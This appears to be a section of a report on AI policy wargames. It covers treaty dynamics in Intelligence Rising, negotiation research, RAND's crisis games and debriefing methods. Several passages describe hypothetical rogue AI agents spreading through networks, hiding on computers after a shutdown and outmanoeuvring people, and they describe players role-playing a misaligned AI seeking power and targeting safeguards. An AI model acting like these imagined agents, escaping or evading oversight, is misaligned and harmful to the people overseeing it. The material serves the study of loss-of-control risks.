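Some of these results are partly due to the rules. Facilitators make defection harder when the parties have put more effort into verification, so treaties with strong verification hold up better partly because the facilitators expect them to. A treaty agreed in the closing minutes is also likely to have weak verification, since the teams have had no turns to build it. The players' own choices are more informative. They deceived each other in most games, yet they rarely prioritized auditing the companies' laboratories.

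Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observe that a state's build-up of military force can be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power. They suggest that this could be because military force inevitably grows in public, while a team can often build cyber power through secret actions. A treaty on AI research faces the same problem as one on cyber power, because a team can also assign its researchers in secret.

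### When attack looks safer than a promise

Suppose the United States is about to deploy radically transformative AI and promises China that it will leave the Chinese government alone. China can't enforce this promise after deployment, because by then the United States may be too powerful to resist. China can still attack beforehand, so it has to decide before deployment whether to attack or rely on the promise.

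This can lead to war even if China's leaders dislike war. In an example with invented values, China's position is worth 0.8 if the United States deploys and keeps its promise, and 0 if it deploys and breaks the promise. An attack has a 50% chance of stopping the American project and returning both sides to a level race, which is worth 0.6 to China. A failed attack is worth 0, so attacking is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 on average. Relying on the promise is worth 0.8 times the chance that the United States keeps it, so China does better by attacking if it thinks that chance is below 37.5%.

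Better American defences would make an attack less attractive to China. If an attack had only a 20% chance of success, China would prefer to attack only if it thought the promise was less than 15% likely to hold. But better defences would also make the United States harder to stop if it turned out to be dishonest, so they are unlikely to reassure China.

A guarantee of each state's autonomy makes losing the race more acceptable only if the losing side believes it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues imagine that China has agreed to let Western states build their own advanced AI even if China gets there first, and ask what would stop China from breaking the agreement. They think this would take very robust technical and institutional measures, some of them inside the AI systems. The rivals would have to design these measures together and then monitor each other's AI development to check that everyone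 had put them in place. No states have cooperated this closely on such sensitive technology before.

The terms are also hard to settle. If China decided that it couldn't allow independent Western systems after all, Western states might have to use Chinese ones, which would probably follow Chinese policy on censorship and surveillance. China would face the same problem if the United States won. The parties would also have to decide what autonomy means for Taiwan or the two Koreas, whose status governments have failed to settle for decades. Two players can write "each state keeps its autonomy" in under a minute without settling any of this.

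The facilitators regard such guarantees as critical when a single AI system is likely to dominate. The calculation supports their reasoning but doesn't show how much a guarantee would change what people do. An organiser could test this by starting half the games with a signed guarantee and a stated way of enforcing it, then counting how often the side that is behind attacks.

### What negotiation experiments found

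Laboratory research on bargaining seems at first to contradict this. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis, found that negotiators under high time pressure were more likely to make concessions, cooperate and reach agreement.

The experiments behind this kind of result are small and quick. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (Druckman, 1993), an earlier meta-analysis of published bargaining experiments, describes their designs and reports the size of their effects as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average correlation between time pressure and willingness to yield in each experiment ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so time pressure accounted for about 7% to 29% of the variation in yielding.

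Smith, Pruitt and Carnevale found the largest effect in an experiment that gave people either 45 or 90 seconds to finish and based their payoffs on what they earned. Yukl and colleagues, whose effect was at the low end, let everyone bargain for 30 minutes but deducted a point from some participants for each minute they used. Carnevale and Lawler compared a 5-minute limit, with a reminder every minute, to a 25-minute limit, with a reminder every five. Their measures of yielding correlated with time pressure at 0.26 to 0.38.

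Time pressure had an even clearer effect on how quickly people agreed, with an average correlation of 0.43. Part of that effect is trivial, since a shorter deadline limits how long people can take. The findings are also mixed, with some experiments showing that very short deadlines leave more pairs without a deal, perhaps especially when their opening offers are far apart.

Stuhlmacher and colleagues also found that time pressure affected strategy less in complex negotiations than in simple ones, and less against a tough, inflexible opponent. It had less effect on cooperation when negotiators had incentives to perform well. All three circumstances apply in an Intelligence Rising endgame, which is complex, often involves inflexible opponents and offers victory as an incentive.

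Druckman's simulated conference on industrial emissions was closer to the games. Some delegates were scientists who knew the subject, and others were diplomats with experience of international negotiation. He built several conditions into each stage, including whether there was a deadline at the end, and afterwards asked the delegates to compare how much each had affected their flexibility. They rated time pressure as a relatively weak influence. Druckman suggests that a deadline may be more compelling in a laboratory task with a short-term payoff than in talks where long-term relationships and side effects matter. People aren't always good judges of what influenced them, but the delegates were the sort of people whose behaviour the AI games try to imitate.

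The same delegates rated media coverage as particularly important in the later stages. Druckman notes that a compromise can look worse when negotiators reach it in public. Secret talks in a game can therefore let a president make concessions without embarrassment, but secrecy also lets a company break the resulting treaty through hidden research.

Players in AI games also negotiate on behalf of others. *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports an experiment in which people played a game with the payoffs of "chicken", where both sides do worst if neither gives way. Time pressure made people less competitive when they negotiated only for themselves, but it had a different effect when they had to answer to a group they represented. The player who speaks for China has to answer to teammates at the same table, so experiments on people negotiating for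 themselves may overstate how much a deadline would help in the game.

The largest difference is enforcement. In a typical experiment, the experimenter pays out whatever the two sides agreed, so nobody can accept a split of the money and then secretly take the other half. If talks fail, the participants lose some points or a few dollars, and neither side can bomb the other's laboratory. The experiments therefore measure whether people sign an agreement, but not whether they comply with it, which is what the defection check measures. Time pressure could easily lead to more signed treaties but fewer that last.

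### Quick deals and closed minds

*Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu, reports two studies in which time pressure increased negotiators' need for closure, the wish to settle on an answer and stop considering others. In one, negotiators under high pressure relied more on stereotypes about their opponent. In the other, they were less likely to give up a mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. As a result, they reached less *integrative* agreements, missing chances for both sides to get more of what each cared about most.

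Suppose that, near the end of a game, the United States mainly wants assurance that nobody deploys an unsafe system, and China mainly wants assurance that its government will survive. A treaty could give both what they want, but players in a hurry may instead haggle over whether a pause lasts six months or twelve, as if every month gained by one side were a month lost by the other. They may also rely on stereotypes. With two minutes left, an American team may respond to its idea of what China is like and miss what the Chinese players have just offered.

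Research on whether to tell the other side about a deadline is less directly relevant. In *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, Don Moore (2004) argued for disclosure. He reasoned that a final deadline binds both parties, because negotiation ends when one side leaves, but a negotiator may think only about its own lack of time. He also reasoned that an opponent who doesn't know about the deadline will concede too slowly. *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes* reports an experiment that varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it and how good each side's alternatives to a deal were. Negotiators gained by revealing their deadlines, however good or bad their alternatives were.

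This evidence calls for some caution. Moore and Francesca Gino recommended in a 2008 paper that negotiators reveal their deadlines. Many Co-Authors' *Living #140* is a page about where that paper's data came from, with space for the two to explain whether they decided to retract it. The page's existence doesn't show that the result is wrong, but the page is worth checking before relying on the result. A later test, *Myopic perception of having a deadline in negotiations*, changed how self-centred people's view of a tight deadline was, then had them bargain under it in pairs. The change affected neither how often they failed to agree nor the final price.

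Even if disclosing a deadline works in a sale, that advice doesn't apply to every date in an AI game. A president who says "I lose office next turn, so we must sign now" reveals a deadline for the talks, but a company that says "we can deploy next turn" tells its rivals how long they have to attack.

### Too few minutes or a real failure?

The most direct test is to run the same scenario and vary only the playing time. In the Berlin format, which suits this test, some tables could get 30 minutes for the summit and others 60, while the briefings, the five days in the story and the two weeks until training stay the same. The host should assign tables at random and put the two groups in separate rooms, so that the tables with 60 minutes don't see the others finish.

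If 50% of the short games and 80% of the long games end in agreement, an organiser would need about 40 tables of each kind, or 400 people in groups of five, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. Few organisers have that many players, but several could use the same scenario and pool their results.

The other pressures need their own comparisons:

| Source of pressure | What to change | What to leave alone |
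|---|---|---|
| Playing time | Give players 60 minutes instead of 30 | The dates in the story and the AI's progress |
| Story deadline | Start training in six months instead of two weeks | The minutes and the AI's progress |
| Pace of AI | Make each level of the technology tree take twice as many turns | The minutes per turn and any dates in the treaty |

A single game can also provide clues about whether teams failed to agree because they ran out of time. The facilitator can stop the final negotiation on time, have every team write down its last offer, and then announce ten extra minutes. If the teams then sign an agreement, a lack of time had probably prevented one earlier. If they repeat their last offers, more time wouldn't have helped. The extension has to be a surprise, because players who expect it will save their concessions for it.

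A notetaker can also record the time of the first offer, the first mention of inspections and the first draft of a complete deal. If somebody proposes inspections three minutes before the end and the others are still asking how inspections would work when time runs out, lack of time probably prevented a deal. If the Chinese team rejected inspections in the second turn and gave the same reason in the fifth, lack of time probably wasn't the reason.

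Teams run short of time partly because they have to draft the treaty themselves, which real leaders leave to their staff. An organiser can hand out a one-page draft with blanks for the length of the pause, the inspectors and the penalties. Druckman's comparison of experiments suggests that people hold to their positions most firmly when they have planned a strategy in a close-knit group and then face a deadline with few issues to trade. Game teams spend their turns in roughly this way. For ten minutes before the last negotiation, the organiser could mix the teams and have them study the verification problem together without defending positions.

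If any of these changes produces more treaties, the organiser should still run the secret defection check on them. The check should use the same wording and odds in short and long games, because otherwise the facilitator could cause a difference in how many treaties survive. If the longer games produce twice as many signatures but parties break the treaties just as often, lack of time explains why players failed to agree. The organiser then has to look for the cause of the cheating in what a team gains by it and whether anyone could punish it.

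## Crisis games for government committees

In RAND's early "Day After AGI" games, all the players belong to one committee of the US government, which hears about a crisis and advises a president who isn't in the room. Nobody plays another country, so the players can't break treaties with each other. They may disagree about what is happening and what to do, but they all want the United States to get through the crisis safely.

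RAND runs the games on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) argues that the effects of AGI could be very large, but are so uncertain that the US government probably can't deal with them mainly through policies made in advance. It is more likely to make policy as crises arise. RAND therefore wants to learn what officials would ask for in a crisis while there is still time to prepare it.

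### A session step by step

In the early scenarios, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in an emergency. The facilitator plays the national security advisor, who convenes the meeting. Smith and colleagues ask for only light role-play. Players represent their department's interests but can depart from them, and they don't have to imitate anyone who has held the job.

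The two hours go like this:

1. An expert briefs the committee on the crisis, using intelligence reports and public information, and answers questions.
2. The facilitator leads a discussion of what the United States should try to achieve, what it could do and what might follow. The committee's fictional staff have already supplied some courses of action.
3. The committee recommends a course to the president.
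4. The story jumps forward and the expert gives a second briefing. The crisis has usually got worse, though sometimes it has just taken an unexpected direction.
5. The committee discusses the new situation and makes another recommendation.
6. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first response. Some groups also *backcast*, which means working backwards from the crisis to what somebody could have done to prevent it or limit the damage.

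The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention is the same as today. This saves a lot of explaining, but time is still short. Girven counted more than 1,400 player hours over RAND's first 52 runs, or about 13 players per two-hour game. Even if the briefings took no time, each player could speak for only about nine minutes. That is enough time to say that the government needs a plan for shutting down infected robots, but not enough to write the plan.

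The organisers write the second turn in advance, so the committee's first recommendation doesn't affect it. Suppose a group advises the president to mobilise against China, and then learns that China had nothing to do with the attack. The players don't have to deal with a mobilisation that is already under way. Fixing the second turn in advance lets RAND repeat the same game with many groups and without adjudication, but it also means that players never see a recommendation fail.

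### Robot Insurgency

The first briefing in Robot Insurgency describes a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. The attack targets self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies, and US intelligence reports similar attacks worldwide. A week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents were responsible. The agents are spreading through systems around the world and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate with anyone, and nobody knows their goals.

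Smith and colleagues ran this scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Everyone in the fourth group came from government, but only one of the 12 people in the third did, and nine were junior analysts. Because the groups differed so much, a point that all four raised probably didn't depend on having senior officials in the room.

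| What players raised | Runs, out of four |
|---|---|
| Who carried out the attack? | 4 |
| Will there be more attacks? | 4 |
| Can the government shut down the machines at risk? | 4 |
| How could the United States attack the rogue agents? | 4 |
| Vital services need backup systems | 4 |
| Washington needs to cooperate with China against a rogue AI | 4 |
| How will the public react? | 2 |
| Shutdown switches could threaten security and civil rights | 2 |
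| The agents have probably compromised ordinary communications | 1 |

Every group asked who was responsible, partly because the organisers had withheld the answer, but also because the players' response depended on it. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move before China could act elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Mobilising against China would have made it hard for the United States to get the Chinese help that players wanted in the other two cases.

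A simple calculation can help the committee decide whether to wait for *attribution*, the work of establishing who carried out an attack. As an invented example, suppose the players think China is 50% likely to be responsible, a rogue AI 30% and terrorists 20%, and that the right response scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Acting now against the most likely suspect has an expected score of 0.5. If investigators could identify the attacker for certain, but the delay would lower the score by *d*, waiting has an expected score of 1 − *d*, so the committee should wait if *d* is below 0.5. If the investigators would be right only 80% of the time, the expected score for waiting is 0.8 − *d* and the limit falls to 0.3. A mistaken attack on a nuclear power should score below 0, which is a further reason to wait.

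Players looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever the attacker is, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers may have entered. These measures reduce *d* in the calculation because they limit the damage while the investigators work.

The discussion of shutting machines down produced the most concrete findings. All four groups wanted to shut them down but doubted that the government could. Officials would need to know which robots and vehicles are in use, and they would need help from the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. A compromised machine might also ignore an order to stop, so some players wanted physical shutoff switches built in. Players also tried to decide which infrastructure to unplug first. The best starting point they could find was the Department of Homeland Security's list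 of critical sectors, but they wanted to know what was most at risk and how to take it offline. This finding is more useful than a general complaint about being unprepared because someone outside the game can check whether the government has a better list.

Both groups that discussed the public wanted a plan for communicating with it, but neither could agree on what to tell people to do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

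The organisers made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action across the four runs as they learned what sharpened the discussion. RAND plans larger changes for future runs, such as letting players identify the attacker quickly or giving them a finished playbook (a written plan for one kind of crisis) to criticise. These changes would test whether what the earlier players wanted would help. If a committee that knows who the attacker is still can't choose a response, quick attribution matters less than the first four groups believed.

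### Loss of control in five other scenarios

RAND's report on loss of control draws on 26 games that RAND ran between June 2025 and February 2026. Each game used one of five scenarios: European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. Robot Insurgency isn't one of them, so the two reports draw on separate games.

It covers more than rogue agents. Players considered what governments, companies and other institutions would need in a period when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control more narrowly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Mass unemployment or public anger wouldn't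 meet that definition, though either could make it harder for a government to respond to a loss of control incident.

RAND sorts what it learned into preparations to make before such an event, decisions likely to matter most once it begins, and playbooks for getting through it. The games give the most direct evidence on the decisions, because players have to face them. RAND infers the preparations and playbooks from what players lacked, which is harder to interpret. A group may ask for a shutdown plan because one would help, or because asking is an easy way to end an argument.

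If players ask for the same thing in a cyber crisis and in a Korean energy crisis, the wording of a single briefing can't be the reason. But all the Infinite Potential scenarios assume that advances in AGI outpace governance, so a conclusion that governments are too slow would partly repeat what the organisers told the players at the start. Details such as which decision was late and whose approval was still pending are more informative.

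Cyber Surprise shows how hard it might be for a government to recognise a loss of control over AI. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions of the game in 2025. In the scenario, China has built an AI called LING MAO that can analyse and write code and fix security flaws. American spies are losing their longstanding access to Chinese networks as flaws are fixed at unprecedented speed. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies, and others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon. The evidence points to China, but the culprit could also be an AI that its operators no longer control, or a third party taking advantage of the confusion.

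Many players wanted to retaliate forcefully. They proposed sabotaging the system or using the remaining access before it disappeared, and some raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it" because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet they had no reliable information about what the Chinese system could do, or even how advanced comparable American models were, and they never learned who was behind the attacks. If the AI had escaped its operators, sabotage might have been in China's interest too, and the two governments could have planned it together, but a committee that assumes China controls the system is unlikely to suggest this.

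### The other scenarios

RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party is starting a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for direct support.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) traced the players' advice to their beliefs about AI. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who expected the first country to reach AGI to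 gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

This is close to the *v* in the earlier calculation about waiting to deploy, the value a team places on a safe victory for its rival. The rules of Intelligence Rising lower *v*. Two Moonshots had no such rules, and some players still preferred staying ahead to making a deal. So competitive rules can't fully explain the racing in these games, although the Two Moonshots scenario did open with news of a Chinese race.

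The players agreed more readily that the government needed some way to check technical claims. They could not independently judge whether China's timetable was realistic or whether the company really had AGI, and a company that asks for public money has a reason to exaggerate.

In Societal Warfare, China runs an information campaign that exploits American anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again formed the Principals Committee. They struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and to decide who was responsible and how to respond in time to be useful. State and local officials might have to deal with such a campaign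 first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved.

RAND also reports that the Chinese messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies, rather than because the messages were convincing. This finding deserves more caution than those about coordination, because nobody played the angry public and the organisers had decided in advance that the campaign would cause unrest. The players could therefore only explain the campaign's success, not test whether it would succeed.

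The virus in Viral Uplift escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to get similar weapons. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that players argued over whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, another no-regret measure because it would also help against a virus that no AI had designed.

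Later games were less like National Security Council meetings. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games with players from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could replace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also noted that income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios.

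The table lists these reports. Some of them share scenarios, so adding up the totals could count the same game twice.

| Report | Games | Period | Shared scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Two months from spring 2025 | None with the two 26-game reports |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | Published October 2025 | None with the two 26-game reports |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | 2025 | Also in the loss-of-control report |
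| Societal Warfare | 7 | June 2025–April 2026 | None with the two 26-game reports |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Published April 2026 | None with the two 26-game reports |
| Loss of control | 26 | June 2025–February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, also in the economic report |
| Economic and societal impacts | 26 | April 2025–May 2026 | Business and Civil Society, also in the loss-of-control report |
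| European games | 17 | October 2025–February 2026 | Probably European Energy, from the loss-of-control report |

For exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, Shamir and colleagues invented FlowGPT, an AI model that the state had publicly backed and funded and that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against its developer, the players had to admit that their own government had made a mistake, and they relied on that same developer to tell them how risky the model was. In the second turn, a competitor released the weights of an equally capable model with few safety constraints, so the government lost the leverage it had in the first turn. The officials concluded that governments should agree beforehand on what makes an AI incident a national crisis, because they had spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding.

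### A simulation with China in the room

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar crisis game with a wider range of roles, which the American think tank ran at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington on 8 April 2025. Participants first learned about the institute's research on AI risks, then received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company. Signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure followed, along with the possibility that China had achieved AGI. Some participants played US government bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and others played foreign actors, including China.

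One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was no plan or manual for any of these events, and that it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat. His second point is a useful warning about RAND's lists of playbooks, because a plan for "the rogue AI crisis" may not fit the one that happens. A plan for isolating a data centre could help in many crises.

The Institute intended to use what it learned from the exercise in research on loss of control and human oversight, funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who hosted the exercise with Jennifer Tang, later co-wrote *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which covers the stage before the crisis meeting. It deals with "indications and warning", the intelligence term for signs that something is about to happen. A committee that recognises such signs would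 begin its first turn earlier, with more options open.

### From notes to findings

RAND draws its findings from notes on what players say during the game, including needs they only imply. After the four Robot Insurgency games, analysts who had watched them compared the notes and picked out the issues that the decisions seemed to depend on. Two RAND colleagues reviewed the report.

Some findings are closer to what the players said than others. Players explicitly asked for plans to shut down vulnerable infrastructure. Two groups also discussed how the public might react, and the analysts drew the reasonable but less direct conclusion that the government needs to track how threatened people feel and how they are likely to respond.

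The form of the notes also affects the result. Notetakers who look for missing capabilities and playbooks will almost always find some. Joel Predd, who co-wrote the Robot Insurgency report, had also published a 2025 paper on the "urgent need for contingency plans" for AGI. He may well be right, but asking people in a game which plans are missing is a weak test of whether plans are the main thing missing. An organiser could add a space in the notes for measures the group considered and rejected, and another for existing plans it thought were good enough.

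RAND later adopted a standard template for notes, which makes games easier to compare. For its report on economic and societal impacts, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the findings from 26 games, then reviewed the result for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can catch invented claims fairly easily by checking the notes, but omissions are harder to spot, especially an objection that only one player raised in one game. A simple check is to have someone summarise three or four games without seeing the tool's summary, then compare the two summaries.

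Most of the reports describe support with words like "many participants" and "some participants". For several points, Robot Insurgency gives the number of runs in which each came up, but not how many players agreed. An organiser can measure support better with almost no extra effort by asking each player to write down a recommendation before the discussion and another after it. The first set shows what people thought before the most senior person spoke.

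RAND paid for Robot Insurgency with operating income and gifts. Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments, Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse and Jaan Tallinn made or recommended some of these gifts. The report on loss of control had the same backers except Tallinn, though Open Philanthropy had by then been renamed Coefficient Giving. RAND says it funded Societal Warfare and the economic games from its own resources, which include unrestricted gifts and payments from its investment fund. It also says that donors have no influence over its findings. Several of these donors fund other work on catastrophic risks from AI, and their gifts may have affected which subjects RAND could afford to study, even if they didn't affect its conclusions.

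### The committee and the rival teams

Committee games are good for finding practical gaps in a government's powers. In Intelligence Rising, the US team can announce that it is shutting down every infected robot and roll dice to see whether it works, but RAND's players have to ask who would give the order, whether the law allows it and which company would carry it out. Former officials are particularly useful players because they know which agencies actually have the necessary powers.

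Disagreements are also easier to learn from when all the players are on the same side. A company player in Intelligence Rising who warns about the danger of AI may believe the warning or may be trying to slow down a competitor. Players on a committee have less reason to bluff. When members of the Two Moonshots committee disagreed about China, an observer could fairly assume that they held different views about AI, and could ask what evidence would change their minds.

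The format's biggest weakness is that no one plays the AI. All four Robot Insurgency groups proposed responses that required companies, other governments and the public to coordinate on a large scale, but only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the networks needed for that coordination. A person playing the AI, as in the AI 2027 exercise, would have had a strong reason to exploit this immediately. RAND's rogue agents existed only in the briefing, so they couldn't listen in or copy themselves elsewhere before the committee cut the power.

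The same problem affects the aggressive advice in Cyber Surprise. Recommending sabotage is easy when no Chinese player can retaliate. In games with rival teams, players also attack each other's AI projects, so the missing opponent doesn't fully explain the aggression. But those players face the consequences, which in one game of Intelligence Rising included a nuclear strike.

Committee players also never see the long-term effects of their advice. In every run of Robot Insurgency, some players wanted AI for cyberdefence and a plan to keep developing it during the crisis. These measures might save the country in the second week but speed up an AI race over the next five years, and the game covers only one week. Built-in shutdown switches could give a future attacker a way to turn off the country's machines. Two groups discussed the switches' security implications while backcasting, after the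 facilitator had asked them to think beyond the immediate emergency. To study effects over years, an organiser needs more turns, as in Intelligence Rising or RAND's Tsunami.

A committee exercise can include an opponent without becoming a full wargame. At the end of the first turn, one player could leave the committee and spend three minutes explaining how the attacker would defeat its plan. The others would then have five minutes to repair it. With more people, a second group could play the Chinese leadership in another room, as long as the organisers write the second briefing after hearing from both groups. Adding the second group requires a break and an adjudicator, and the game will vary somewhat from run to run. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges Congress to promote games driven by AI agents, which could try out different Chinese, Russian or Iranian campaigns and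 expose planners' assumptions. An agent can replay the same crisis many times, but planners would still have to check whether it behaves like the government it represents.

An organiser with time for two sessions could use both formats. In the first session, the committee lists the powers and plans it wishes it had. In the second, a game with rival teams, the organiser writes two or three of these into the American team's briefing, gives the other side an hour to get around them, and sees which still work.

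## Debriefing players and measuring how their views change

In the online game of Intelligence Rising that ended in a nuclear strike, a treaty negotiated by one of the American players collapsed in about ten minutes. Alphabet had started work on AGI, the US team had already used both of its actions for the turn, and he spent two of those minutes frustrated and unable to act. He said afterwards that the fate of the world might come down to two minutes like those. Leaders in a real crisis may well freeze too, but no rule limits a real president to two actions every two years, so part of what he learned was about the game. A good debrief gives players a chance to notice this before they apply the lesson to real crises.

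### A debrief in five steps

For a game of four or five hours, 45 minutes of debriefing is a reasonable allowance. Players should begin by writing down their objections to the facilitator's rulings and answering any survey questions, before they hear what everyone else thinks. The discussion then goes in this order:

1. Players leave their roles. They change seats, use their own names and mention something their character did that they wouldn't defend. This can feel a little childish, but people do unpleasant things to each other in these games. In the online game, the person playing China redrafted the treaty in a hurry and left out China's promise not to hack anyone, and the American player signed without noticing. Players who still feel cheated or ashamed will spend the debrief defending themselves.
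2. The group reconstructs what happened. The facilitator draws a timeline and asks each team what it believed at each point. This has to come before any secrets come out, because people who know how a story ended find it hard to remember what they had expected.
3. Everyone reveals their secret aims and moves, and the facilitator adds the thefts and failed rolls that nobody noticed. Avin and colleagues also have players judge how well their role did against its goal. In the online game, the US team had agreed to look away while Alphabet researched cyber weapons, and Alphabet went for AGI instead. Players who don't know about that deal will blame the broken treaty on Alphabet alone.
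4. The group separates what the rules caused from what players chose. At each turning point, the facilitator asks what a different player could have done with the same briefing, and what would have happened under a different ruling.
5. Each player names a real decision they expect to make in the next six months and says whether the game would change it. "I'll take AI more seriously" isn't an answer. "No" is a perfectly good one.

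The fourth step is the easiest to skip, because the facilitator has to admit that some of the drama came from the rules. A table on a whiteboard helps. For the online game it might look like this:

| Turning point | What the rules or rulings contributed | What the players chose |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone learns that Alphabet is working on AGI | Alphabet's player wanted to do it in secret but didn't understand how secret actions worked | To pursue AGI despite the treaty |
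| The US team doesn't stop Alphabet | The team had no actions left | To look away from the research on cyber weapons |
| China attacks with military force | The facilitator had said that other countries would condone it | To attack |
| The US team backs Alphabet's attempt at AGI | The team first offered to submit to China, but the facilitator gave this a very low chance and the dice refused it | To gamble on AGI once that offer had failed |

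In the first row, a player's confusion about the rules for secret actions helped start a nuclear war in the game. Anyone who hears only the story of the game will assume that Alphabet was brazen.

In some games, players also settle the ending during the final discussion. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* describes an exercise in Washington, based on AI 2027, in which the AI openly went rogue and the players shut down AI systems around the world. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players largely agreed, without playing out the rest, that this AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, so they had lost.

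The players may have been right, but they could have held this opinion about superintelligence before the game. A facilitator could have asked them what the AI would need in order to grow again from a few computers, and who might notice. According to the account, the players had also unplugged every AI that might have competed with the rogue one. Someone who believes that friendly AIs could have contained it would instead conclude from the same game that the shutdown was the mistake.

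The Berlin summit leaves only five minutes for wrapping up, which is enough for players to read out their private aims and each write down one thing the scenario forced them to do. People who stay afterward can do the rest of the debrief.

### What facilitators and players report

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players' beliefs can change a lot, which wasn't obvious to the researchers when they began. Playing made it normal to talk about AI transforming society, a subject that people might avoid at work as too speculative. Many players became humbler about strategic plans after other teams thwarted theirs. Those who played a government or a company also better understood its motives and constraints, and had less faith in good intentions.

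The facilitators describe all of this as impressions from talking to players during and right after games. They promised a more rigorous study based on surveys and interviews. If that study has appeared, it isn't easy to find. The Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences (HvA) also planned to interview the players of its megagame and promised a post on how their understanding of AI ethics had changed.

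The facilitators' impressions are some evidence, since each of the three ran between 15 and 20 of the 43 games. But they saw players at the most exciting moment, and a player who found the game silly would probably be too polite to say so. The facilitators also say that the experience often conveys the scale and speed of AI-driven change better than abstract discussion does. Watching games can't show this, because it requires a comparison with similar people who had the abstract discussion instead.

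A change in what players talk about may also not reflect a change in what they believe. In the first turns, players mostly raised concerns about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, and later they turned to catastrophic risks. The technology tree almost guarantees this shift, because the dangerous systems are at the far end of it. A player can spend the last hour arguing about the end of the world and still find the idea far-fetched after the game.

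The facilitators' opinions can also bias the measure. Players often resisted the idea that a single company could become rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under the heading of misconceptions and cite the East India Company as a precedent, though they acknowledge that the players may have been realistic about markets. A survey that counts agreement with the facilitator as learning would record these players as having failed to learn, even though their objection may have been sensible.

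First-person accounts give more detail about what changed. Adler writes that playing the AI gave him a perspective on what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned system. He already believed there was a risk, because he shares the AI 2027 team's view that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want. Asking him only for the probability of catastrophe might therefore have shown no change. It would be better to ask players like him how a misaligned AI would try to gain power and which safeguard it would target first.

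The American player in the online game found it unnerving how easily he had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning. It is less clear what he learned about how a president would act, because he had alternated between portraying a realistic administration and playing an altruist who had got into government. The person playing China had expected the others to be kind and cooperative, and planned before the game to outmanoeuvre them, partly to teach them a useful lesson about dealing with ruthless people.

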